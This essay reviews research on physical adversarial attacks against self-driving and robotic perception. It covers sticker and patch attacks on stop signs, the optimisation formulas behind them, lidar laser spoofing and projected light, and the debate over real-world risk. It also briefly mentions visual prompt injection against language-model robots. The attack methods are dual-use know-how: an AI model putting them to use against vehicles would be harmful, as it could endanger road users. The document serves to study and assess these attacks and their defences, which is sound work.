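# How serious are physical adversarial attacks on autonomous systems?

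## What a physical adversarial attack is, and what is disputed

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the world (to an object, a surface, the light or a signal) that makes a machine's perception go wrong, without any access to the machine's software. The usual targets are cars, drones and robots, which steer by what their cameras and other sensors pick up. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 150 papers. Researchers disagree about how much danger the attacks pose outside the laboratory.

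In the best-known example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a layout that a passer-by would take for graffiti. Their paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested the sign on an image classifier, a neural network that assigns one label to a whole picture. They had trained it to recognise 17 common American road signs. The classifier labelled the clean sign correctly every time. With the stickers on, it labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 camera positions, which ranged from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off to the side. The team then filmed the sign with a smartphone fixed to a car, approaching from about 250 feet at no more than 20 mph. They tested every tenth frame, and the classifier labelled 84.8% of those frames as the speed limit. A second classifier, trained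 mostly on German signs, gave the intended wrong label from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

These high numbers come from a narrow test. The team built both classifiers and had full access to their workings. It cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame, and no vehicle acted on the output. With a looser, partly random crop, the first classifier gave the intended label in 70% of pictures and the second in 60%, although they gave some wrong label in 90% and 100%. A few of the successes were also by small margins. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, for example, the first classifier scored "speed limit" at 0.37 and "stop" at 0.31. In *Three Paper Thursday*, a guest post on a security blog, Shepherd objects that the team altered both training datasets without explaining the specific changes. The paper does describe them in outline (the team kept the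 17 most common signs in one set and swapped American stop signs into the other), so this seems a smaller problem than the cropping. A car's camera captures a whole street scene, in which a detector must first find the sign. Within months, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that two standard detectors still found the stickered signs.

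### How the pattern is computed

Attacks on image classifiers began with single pictures. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the output, and can repeat the step until the label flips. A pattern made this way often stops working as soon as the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by computing the pattern against a whole range of views at once, a method they named Expectation Over Transformation. In the sticker attack the same idea takes this form:

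$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, a change of colour at each pixel. $M_x$ is a mask, a grid of ones where stickers may go and zeros everywhere else, which keeps the change on the sign. The bars $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ measure the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that size is penalised. NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern needs colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, which drives the misclassification, $f_\theta$ is the classifier with its weights $\theta$, $y^*$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $J$ is the loss, the distance between the classifier's output and that label. Each $x_i$ is one picture of the sign, drawn from $X^V$, the range of distances, angles and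 lighting conditions. $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in that picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all the draws. Minimising the sum therefore yields a small, printable pattern that pushes the classifier towards the wrong label across the whole range of views.

Eykholt and colleagues filled $X^V$ with real photographs as well as artificial changes of brightness, crop and position. Athalye and colleagues simulated everything, including the three-dimensional rendering of an object, and then printed the result. Their classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, and a printed baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. They also found that an attack meant to work under a wider range of conditions generally has to change the object more, so a pattern meant to work throughout a car's approach must be more conspicuous than one meant for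 a single photograph.

The formula optimises an average, so a pattern can score well on average and still fail at the distance at which a car has to decide whether to brake.

### What counts as a physical attack

Wei and colleagues break a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, having a sensor capture it, and causing the model's error. A digital attack alters the image file directly, so nothing needs manufacturing and the change can be too faint for a person to notice, whereas a physical pattern has to be strong enough for the camera to record. An attacker using a sticker needs access only to the roadside, not to the vehicle's computers or communications. Breaking into those is network hacking, which is a separate subject with its own defences, as is tampering with a model's training data.

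Stickers are only one of the means. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey that analysed 121 papers on sensor attacks and their countermeasures, describe the rest of the range:

- Printed patterns, or adversarial patches, go on signs, vehicles or road surfaces and cause errors when they enter the camera's view.
- Shaped objects, such as 3D-printed or reflective structures, distort what lidar (laser ranging) measures, and sometimes what the camera records too.
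- Projected light casts a pattern onto a road, a vehicle or a building, and the attacker can switch it off again.
- Lasers timed to match a lidar's own pulses add false points to its scan or mask real ones, and a laser aimed at a camera can spoil its recognition of traffic lights.
- Sound at a resonant frequency shakes the tiny motion sensors inside a drone or car, or upsets a camera's stabiliser and blurs the picture.
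- Electromagnetic interference induces false signals in a sensor's circuits and wiring.

Zhang and colleagues rate sound and electromagnetic interference as hard to use in practice because both need close range and precise alignment. Their survey also covers forged satellite-navigation signals, which corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position more than its perception of its surroundings.

Most work on cars concerns one of two effects. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting an object that is there, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian. An appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the likely results as missed signs, speeding and sudden emergency braking. The original stickers made the system misclassify a sign rather than miss it, but the practical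 result is much the same for a car that should stop.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the aim. In a white-box attack, such as the one by Eykholt and colleagues, the attacker knows the inner workings of the target model, while in a black-box attack the attacker does not. Car makers keep their models secret, so an attack on a commercial car is normally black-box and depends on transfer, which means that the attacker computes the pattern on a model they can inspect and hopes it also works on the hidden one. Eykholt and colleagues defended their white-box setting partly by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering. Wang and colleagues, writing seven years later about popular cars, knew of no effective general way to do that. Chi, Msahli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*,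 assume a black-box attacker who can still look up which sensors a car carries, and who may have the money to buy the same sensors or the car itself to practise on.

### From the sensor to the brakes

An attack that makes a vision system mislabel an object changes how the car drives only if the error carries through the chain of programs between the camera and the brakes. Much of the dispute is about where in that chain an attack stops having an effect.

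In the standard design, sensors record the scene, and a detector marks each object with a box and a label. A tracker links the detections across frames, turning a flickering series of boxes into one object with a position and a speed. A prediction module estimates where other road users will go. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Many vehicles also use sensor fusion, which combines camera, lidar and radar into one estimate of the surroundings. In *SoK*, another survey, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) stress that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error at the first stage can cascade into a collision.

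An attack can fool a car's detector without changing how the car drives. A tracker tolerates a few missed frames, so an attack that hides a stop sign has to succeed frame after frame, and at the right distance. In the simulations in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. If the tracker has already registered the sign from farther away than that, a pattern that hides it perfectly at 5 metres comes too late. Some cars on sale also store a detected sign until they have passed it, a design known as spatial memorization.

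Later stages of the chain can filter out errors, but they can also turn a modest error into a dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who uses a laser to plant a ghost vehicle in a lidar scan. The ghost must appear very close to the car to trigger hard braking directly, and that is difficult to achieve against modern lidar. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to create. If the attacker can sustain it over many frames, the tracker accepts it, the prediction module projects its path across the car's, and the planner brakes hard for a vehicle that does not exist. This medium-range attack works only if the false lidar data outweighs the camera data when the system fuses the two.

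Component-level success therefore has to be distinguished from system-level effect. Component-level success is the share of images or frames in which the attacked model, taken on its own, gives the wrong output, such as the 84.8% from the drive-by test. A system-level effect is a wrong action by the whole vehicle or robot. The 2023 simulations measured this as the share of runs in which the car went past the stop line. An attack can score high on the first measure and zero on the second. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) repeats this point as a reason to test complete systems on real hardware, with the car's movements affecting what its camera records next.

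The stakes also depend on whether a human is watching, which varies across the levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot may steer and brake, but a person must supervise them. In many ordinary cars, traffic sign recognition does little more than show an icon to a driver who can see the real sign. A driverless vehicle, such as a robotaxi, has no human ready to take over, and its planner acts on the perceived scene alone. Such vehicles usually have other safeguards, as they tend to have more sensors and many rely on detailed maps. Zhang and colleagues treat a misread sign as a possible cause of a traffic violation only when the vehicle has no map data to check it against.

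### The two views

The sceptical view is that physical adversarial attacks are a minor or overstated danger to the systems now in use. Lu and colleagues put forward an early version of this view in 2017. Shepherd accepts that such attacks are possible but asks for more credible evidence before anyone calls the threat imminent. The critical-threat view is that the attacks are grave enough to need defences and rules now, before a serious incident. Khan and colleagues come close to this view when they describe coordinated attacks on several sensors as a practical and significant threat. Chi and colleagues treat attackers as having the advantage in the physical world, where they have more room for covert action. The two camps differ less over the published results than over how well those results apply in real-world conditions. Khan and colleagues themselves list limited real-world testing among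 the gaps in the field.

Five questions are in dispute. The most basic is whether the attacks work on real products, since researchers develop nearly all of them on open academic models. If they do, the next question is whether the resulting errors cause harm or whether trackers, planners and human drivers compensate for them. Both are experimental questions.

Whether anyone would mount such an attack is harder to test, because it depends on motive. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cut the sign down without knowing anything about neural networks. But stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for weeks without anyone suspecting an attack.

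Another open question is whether newer systems are more vulnerable than the cars used in most of the experiments. A robotaxi fleet runs similar software in every vehicle, so a pattern that works on one might work on all of them. Drones have fewer sensors to check against one another. Robots built on language models have their own weakness, visual prompt injection, in which the model treats text placed in the scene as an instruction.

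The last dispute is over whether defences suffice. Sceptics rely mainly on sensor fusion, since an object that disappears from the lidar scan may still show up on camera. Khan and colleagues reply that fusion gives attackers a new target: the rules the system uses to resolve conflicts between its sensors. There is little published evidence on this point. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization that Zhang and colleagues catalogued, researchers had tried only 4 against a system with sensor fusion.

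## The case that the threat is overstated

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records the sign from changing distances and angles. The first sceptics, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, suspected that adversarial patterns would stop working as the camera moved, so a car would still read the sign correctly in most frames. Earlier physical tests had mostly relied on single photographs taken from close by. They published their experiments in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* in July 2017, shortly before the sticker attack appeared. Later sceptics asked why an attacker would bother with a pattern at all, and how an outsider could learn enough about a car's software to design one.

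### Patterns and distance

The team took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car window. They cropped 100 of these to the sign and altered each crop in three ways against YOLO, a widely used open-source detector. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The simplest of the three methods, the fast sign method (after the plus or minus sign of a gradient), changes every pixel in a single step:

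$$X' = X-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X,y_{\mathrm{fool}})\big)$$

$X$ is the original picture and $X'$ the altered one. $J$ is the loss, measured here against a target $y_{\mathrm{fool}}$. For a detector, the target is a row of near-zero values, meaning that it finds nothing. The gradient $\nabla_X J$ shows how changing each pixel affects the loss, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. Lu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 51 on a scale from 0 to 255, which produces a strong, visible pattern. The iterative method takes many smaller steps of the same kind. The L-BFGS method, named after an optimisation algorithm, searches for a small change that still gives the wrong output.

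As a check, they altered another 30 photographs to fool a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves, and ran YOLO on those prints too. The table gives YOLO's detection rate for altered signs as a percentage of its rate for clean signs at the same distance, so 100% means the pattern made no difference.

| Model the pattern was meant to fool | Method | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
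| Detector (YOLO) | Fast sign | 88% | 104% |
| Detector (YOLO) | Iterative | 45% | 96% |
| Detector (YOLO) | L-BFGS | 52% | 118% |
| Classifier | Fast sign | 70% | 23% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 100% | 113% |

The main result is for the iterative attack on the YOLO detector. At half a metre, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the clean ones. At a metre and a half, it found 27% and 28%. The gap closed because YOLO found far fewer clean signs, which makes the result less impressive. A car with that detector would miss most stop signs at the longer distance even without an attacker. A second measure partly answers this objection. Among signs that YOLO detected when clean but missed when the image file was altered, the share it detected again in a photograph of the print rose from 32% to 86% between the two distances. The pattern itself therefore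 probably did stop working.

A bigger weakness is that the formula contains a single picture $X$, so it doesn't reward a pattern for working at a second distance. The experiment therefore showed that patterns computed for one view tend to fail from others, but it didn't test how a pattern computed for many views would do. One row of the table is also evidence against the sceptics' case. The fast sign patterns computed against the classifier grew stronger with distance. From 1.5 metres, YOLO found only about 2 of those 30 signs, compared with about 9 of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues explained that the patterns against the detector consisted of fine detail, which a distant camera cannot resolve, while those against the classifier were coarser. If they were right, a coarse pattern could work from far away.

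They also fixed printed signs over a stop sign and drove a car towards it several times, with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO running at two frames a second. YOLO labelled one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. From this they argued that a control system needs only a rolling majority vote over recent frames. The patterns seemed weakest from far away, so the vote would begin with many correct detections. They concluded that such attacks might amount to "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could construct a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

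Athalye (2017) replied the following week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, and conceded the sceptics' point about ordinary adversarial patterns. He had altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the right label. He then made a new picture using the method that he and his colleagues named Expectation Over Transformation, and it fooled the classifier under random rescalings, rotations and shifts. That answered the sceptics' question for classifiers, but the cat existed only as an image file, and nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object across a range of distances.

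### Classifiers and detectors

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker group's own pictures and videos. The group supplied full-resolution footage on request. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper includes sample frames and videos but no detection rates, because the team thought the effect was too obvious to need a significance test.

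Its more lasting contribution is explaining why detectors should be harder to fool than classifiers. The sticker group cropped and resized each picture to fit the sign, which removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to place its own box, and it does so inaccurately, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage at a different offset and scale each time. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes. The sticker group's classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, where changing a few pixels can have a large effect, while each prediction in YOLO uses at least 64 by 64.

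Lu and colleagues also had a theoretical doubt. A network that labels ordinary photographs accurately makes few errors on pictures that look ordinary, so the set of adversarial pictures must be small. For a pattern to work across two viewing angles and a range of scales, that small set must contain a continuous three-dimensional sheet of errors. They saw no obvious reason for a network's errors to be arranged this way, and thought it more likely that the cropping had removed the variation. They concluded that there was no evidence yet of a physical object that fooled a detector, but did not claim that detectors were immune. They thought a pattern that works occasionally, from the right viewpoint, was more likely to exist than one that works consistently, and would be much less of a nuisance.

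Shepherd bases his doubts largely on this October result. He wants to see attacks that fool a broader range of off-the-shelf detectors in varied conditions. But none of the three papers he examines tests a pattern designed to fool a detector, and such patterns appeared within two months.

In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) described new stickers designed to fool the object detector YOLO. In a short video, YOLO detected the stickered stop sign only when the camera was close, which they thought would leave a car too little time to brake. In Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the group put the distance at about 3 to 4 feet. The same stickers also fooled another detector, Faster R-CNN, in many frames. The evidence was thin, because the note offered only a few pictures and one video and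 left the algorithm for a later paper.

The sceptics' own demonstration, in Lu, Sibai and Fabry's *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), was based on more data. They computed patterns against Faster R-CNN using frames from 12 videos, each filmed while approaching a stop sign. They gradually lowered the detector's average stop-sign score across all the frames, so the pattern had to work from many distances, and it also worked on new video files. They then printed three versions, stuck them to a real stop sign and drove past. The two milder patterns had little effect. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 121 of 185 frames with one and 86 of 201 with the other, roughly the rates for a clean sign nearby. With the third, far more extreme pattern, it detected the sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the clean sign.

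That third result depended heavily on the background. With trees behind the signs, the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the clean one in 71 of 77. With sky behind them, the gap was much smaller, at 65 of 132 frames and 80 of 128. Lu and colleagues suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped the attack. The clean signs were also smaller than the altered ones (20 inches across against 30), which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the attack. Small stickers in place of a full cover failed almost entirely. Although the team had now built the kind of object for which it had found no evidence in October, it concluded that fooling a detector takes large, obvious changes and that the box-placing step acts as a natural defence.

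One of these results undermines their July argument. They had expected attacks to be weakest at long range, so that a majority vote would start with correct frames. In December they found the opposite, that it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby sign. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN found the extreme pattern in 48 of 51 close-range frames. The sticker group's video showed the same thing. A car records the distant frames first, so a vote over recent frames would begin with misses and might not become correct until the car was nearly at the line.

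### How much of the first argument survives

Two papers in 2018 closed most of the gap between attacks on classifiers and attacks on detectors. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied Expectation Over Transformation to Faster R-CNN. They complained that the sceptics' successful sign was so heavily altered, and contrasted so little with its background, that even people would struggle to see it. Their own version changes only the red area, not the white lettering. Their strongest pattern made the detector report the stop sign as a person in 87% of indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away at angles up to 60 degrees. They also filmed the signs through the windscreen of a moving car and reported consistent success. These attacks were all white-box, and they left open whether the method would work without access to the model.

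Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, supplied the algorithm and the figures that their note had lacked. The version of YOLO they attacked divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so 1,805 boxes could each report a stop sign. A hiding attack has to silence them all. The team therefore minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

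$$J_d(x,y)=\max_{s,\,b}\;P\big(s,b,y,f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $s$ runs over the cells and $b$ over the boxes in each, and $P$ extracts from the detector's output $f_\theta(x)$ the probability that the box holds an object of class $y$, a stop sign. Once the largest of these probabilities falls below the detection threshold, the detector misses the sign. Their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as the sceptics had predicted. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random while computing the pattern. They also added a term that penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because smoother patterns worked from farther away. This finding agrees with the explanation Lu and colleagues gave in July for their one anomalous row.

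The team filmed each altered sign from 30 feet until it left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it:

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues addressed the majority-vote argument. They agreed that a real system would normally act on most of its predictions rather than a few frames, but said their attack hid the sign in most frames. That was true for YOLO, whose workings they knew, but not for the detector they had not optimised against when it was tested outdoors. In that test the stickers hid the sign in fewer than one frame in five, so a simple vote would probably have found it. An outsider attacking a commercial car would also be using an attack that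 was not optimised against the car's detector. Some of the misses in the outdoor test may not even be due to the stickers, because the paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same places.

Much of the evidence on both sides also comes from tests done too close to the sign. An A4 print at 0.5 and 1.5 metres fills about as much of the image as a 30-inch sign at 2 and 5 metres. Thirty feet is 9 metres, well short of the roughly 15 metres that a car at 30 mph needed to stop in the 2023 simulations, so a car that first missed the sign at 9 metres might already have detected it and begun braking. Eykholt and colleagues called the effect on a whole vehicle an important open question.

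The July claim that distance alone would defeat these attacks is therefore wrong. It is still reasonable to make the narrower claim that a pattern is much less effective when it has to work outdoors, from many distances and on a detector it wasn't designed for, and that making it stronger generally makes it easier to notice.

### Why not knock the sign over?

An attack can work without being useful to a real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would actually use one. They mainly criticised research on defences, where they counted well over fifty papers that assumed the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep a change indistinguishable from the original, and found none. Spammers, for example, build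 their images from scratch, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, which their viewers tolerate.

The adversarial stop sign was perhaps the most common justification given in papers on adversarial attacks. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. Knocking it down defeats any detector, from every angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning, whereas an adversarial pattern takes expertise and may not transfer to the car's detector. In *Talk Proposal* (2019), the ShapeShifter team, which made such patterns, confirmed that they take effort. The team went through repeated rounds of computing, manufacturing and testing before an attack worked, and also considered which surfaces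 an attacker could alter without arousing suspicion.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the changes they can make. In the strictest setting, the change must be undetectable. In the middle settings, it must preserve the content, or the object must look unsuspicious to a person. In the loosest, the attacker can make any change. Their argument is close to decisive against research on the strictest setting, but physical attacks mostly belong in the middle, because a stickered stop sign only has to pass as a vandalised one. Gilmer and colleagues regard the middle settings as realistic. One of their examples is a group of banned people who disguise themselves to get past a face-recognition camera while human guards watch.

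Gilmer and colleagues apply their point about simpler methods to the sticker attack by name, and it is a strong objection there, because a vandal who only wants to cause a crash doesn't need a neural network. The objection is weaker if the attacker has other aims. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may stay in use longer before anyone detects it. A missing sign also endangers every driver at the junction and is likely to prompt a report, whereas an adversarial pattern can affect machines without affecting people. That selectivity would matter to someone who wanted to discredit driverless cars in particular, although this doesn't show that any such person exists.

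The crude substitute also depends on the kind of attack. Instead of hiding a sign from a detector, an attacker can remove it. To make a sign appear, anyone can hold up a real stop sign or wear a commercially available shirt with a road sign on it. But people notice a stop sign on a shirt, and Eykholt and colleagues intended their patterned stickers to be something a person would ignore. In preliminary tests with the stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO mistakenly detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. An attack that hides a pedestrian or another vehicle has no crude substitute comparable to putting a bag over a sign.

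Gilmer and colleagues also make an argument that depends less on attackers' motives. Signs blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack signs they should have. A self-driving car must handle those cases safely anyway, and a car that copes with a missing stop sign should cope with one that an attacker has hidden. This seems right for signs, provided the car has another source of information, such as a map or the behaviour of cross traffic. The argument does not apply to hidden pedestrians, because a car has no safe default for a person it has failed to detect.

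They also warn that defences have a price, since many of those they reviewed make the model worse on ordinary pictures. The trade-off takes a simple form. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, $a$ the error that a defence removes on those inputs, and $c$ the error that it adds on all the others. The defence reduces total error only if

$$q\,a>(1-q)\,c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{c}{a+c}.$$

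In one comparison of models that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the defence breaks even on total errors only if 7.1% of inputs are adversarial. Nobody supposes that 7% of stop signs carry an adversarial pattern, so by this calculation a car maker should leave the defence out. But the calculation treats every error as equally serious. A defence that increases total errors could still be justified if it prevents a rare attack from causing a collision. Gilmer and colleagues themselves say that the calculation should include how serious each kind of error is.

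Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of it in a separate subsection. His colleagues held that a model with more ordinary errors should be easier to attack. He replied that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them on many models. This is the best answer to the fallen stop sign argument. Knocking down a sign affects one junction and an attacker must start again at the next, while anyone can reprint a pattern that works. But this answer depends entirely on transfer, and the outdoor figures for Faster R-CNN are a reason for caution.

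### What an outsider knows, and how humans compare

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, reviewed 14 published attacks relevant to autonomous vehicles and found four recurring requirements. Many attacks need the model's parameters. Others need only its output, but for so many queries that the attacker must have a copy of the model. Some change the image after the camera has captured it, which requires control of the car's internal network. Patches don't require that control, but the attacker has to know which road the target will take and needs suitable weather and light. In their view, a realistic attacker has neither the model nor its training data and cannot easily tamper with the sensors.

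Some of these objections do not apply to physical attacks. Altering the image inside the car is a digital attack, and its difficulty is one reason researchers turned to stickers. Knowing the victim's route matters to an attacker targeting a particular passenger, but someone willing to stop any car can wait at a busy junction. Attackers can also sometimes tamper with a sensor without access to the vehicle, as in the laser and projection attacks.

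The serious obstacle for attackers is the secrecy of the model. Marchiori and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can compute a pattern on a substitute model, but they cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which simple image manipulations often did better than transferred patterns. The drop from 63.5% to 18.9% for outdoor stickers is consistent with this. They recommend that makers keep their models closed until effective defences exist, though they admit that this is security by obscurity. It is a reasonable stopgap, but a leaked or reconstructed model would allow white-box attacks on every car that runs it.

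Marchiori and colleagues also propose asking whether an automated car under attack would still be safer than a human driver, whereas research on attacks usually compares a system under attack with the same system left alone. For automation levels 1 to 5, they consider how easy an attack is, how fast the driver (human or machine) responds, how quickly driving returns to normal, and how well the driver adapts to new attacks. They find that attacks become more feasible as automation increases, because more components are exposed and crude disruption becomes easier, even where causing a targeted error remains hard. They expect highly automated cars to make up for this by recovering faster and learning from attacks. At level 4 (driverless operation within set areas), they see a safety benefit, provided attackers cannot access the model's parameters or training data.

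With that condition, the paper supports at most a qualified scepticism. It also criticises studies of automated driving for neglecting the weaknesses of machine learning. The paper is a work in progress that reports no experiment and leaves practical testing to future work. Its ratings are its authors' judgements, drawn from the literature. The claim that a highly automated car recovers faster from an attack is plausible for a temporary error but much less so for a collision.

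Automated cars should still be compared with human drivers, who misread signs too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage, smoke and odd lighting deceive human observers. If automated cars prevented many ordinary crashes and attacks caused a few, keeping humans at the wheel for fear of attacks would lead to more deaths. Settling this would require the crash rate of human drivers, the crash rate of automated cars without attacks, and the number of crashes that attacks would add. Marchiori and colleagues estimate none of these. The comparison helps decide whether to allow automated cars on the road, but a manufacturer deciding whether to fix a known weakness has to weigh the cost of the fix against the harm it prevents, however badly humans drive.

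In July 2017, sceptics thought that the changing distance and angle of an approaching car might make the attacks harmless. By 2025 and 2026, researchers who regard the attacks as a serious problem, such as the survey teams led by Zhang and by Khan, were also raising doubts, because too few researchers had tested the attacks in real-world conditions or against sensor fusion.

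## The case for treating the threat as critical

Some researchers think the sceptics were too reassured by the failures of early attacks. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a Lancaster University survey of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) accept that the altered signs tested by Lu and colleagues did not fool detectors at every distance and angle. But they argue that those tests used printed signs in a simplified setting, and that later attacks work better when the viewpoint changes. They also expect attacks to become more advanced as autonomous systems evolve. They write that physical attacks "are considered critical and warrant urgent attention".

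Others make much the same case. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviews 94 attacks and calls for stronger defences. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats reliable vision as a condition for driving without human intervention. The best-known official statement is *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. It does not commit the Commission to any policy.

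Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker needs no access to the vehicle's software. Guesmi and colleagues and Dede and colleagues both say so.
2. The weakness belongs to learned perception in general and not to one faulty product. All four groups hold this.
3. Errors of perception can kill. All four groups hold this too.
4. One pattern may work on every vehicle that runs the same software. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues make an even broader claim, about different platforms.
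5. Driverless operation removes the human who would have corrected the error. Dede and colleagues and Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rely on this.
6. Vehicles and rules change slowly, so defences must come before the first serious incident. Dede and colleagues argue for early preparation, but not on the ground that rules are slow.

The conclusion is that manufacturers and regulators should act now.

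### Attacking from outside

The claim about access has the best support, because experiments have shown that stickers and projected light can mislead a vision model without anyone accessing its computer. Guesmi and colleagues therefore call physical attacks a "more substantial and realistic threat" to society than digital ones. Changing light, distorted shapes and the limits of real cameras make physical attacks difficult for both attackers and researchers, and Guesmi and colleagues say this is why most research is still on digital attacks.

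An attacker who needs no access may still need a lot of knowledge. In the steps Dede and colleagues describe, the attacker first studies the target's cameras and classifier, then may have to try several patterns, and must test them physically before altering a real sign.

Experiments also suggest that the weakness is general. Guesmi and colleagues reviewed 94 attacks covering 12 tasks, from recognising signs to estimating depth. Gupta and Passerone describe an object that misled seven models for three-dimensional scenes, on three datasets, even though the attacker could see only each model's final output. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that cars and robots often use the same general-purpose networks as other vision systems and so inherit their flaws.

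One explanation for the weakness, which Guesmi and colleagues take from earlier work by Goodfellow, starts with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker moves every input by a small amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction that raises the score, the new score is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i+\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

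Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear model's output, and a picture contains a great many pixels. In one worked example, moving each input by 0.5 raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%. A neural network is not linear as a whole, but it may behave almost linearly around a given picture. Other researchers attribute the vulnerability to training data that covers too few of the features a model will encounter, and Guesmi and colleagues report no consensus on the cause. The linear explanation also fits digital attacks better than stickers, which change a small part of the scene by a large amount.

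### Deaths, and the number of cars

The claim that errors can kill is supported by a mixture of imagined cases and ordinary accidents. Guesmi and colleagues imagine a car that misses a stop sign and causes a collision. Dede and colleagues list the deaths of drivers, passengers and pedestrians among the possible results of an altered sign or road marking. Gupta and Passerone cite two real crashes: a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot, and one in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian. Nobody had attacked either car, but the crashes are still relevant because a collision is just as dangerous when the car missed the obstacle by accident as when someone hid it on purpose.

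They don't show how often an attack would lead to a crash. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues include a table of "real-world impacts" drawn from eight papers, but several of its entries are possibilities, such as "potential crashes". The one entry that mentions casualties cites another survey.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also distinguish between misclassifying an object and failing to detect it. A car that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign will plan the wrong action, but it can still detect the road and everything on it. If it fails to detect a pedestrian in a patterned T-shirt, it can't plan to avoid them. The claim that errors can kill is therefore strongest for attacks that hide people and vehicles.

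Cars with the same software and cameras will probably make the same mistakes. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue that similarities between models also let attackers scale an attack across different platforms. That depends on attacks transferring from one model to another, and transfer was weak when Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers outdoors.

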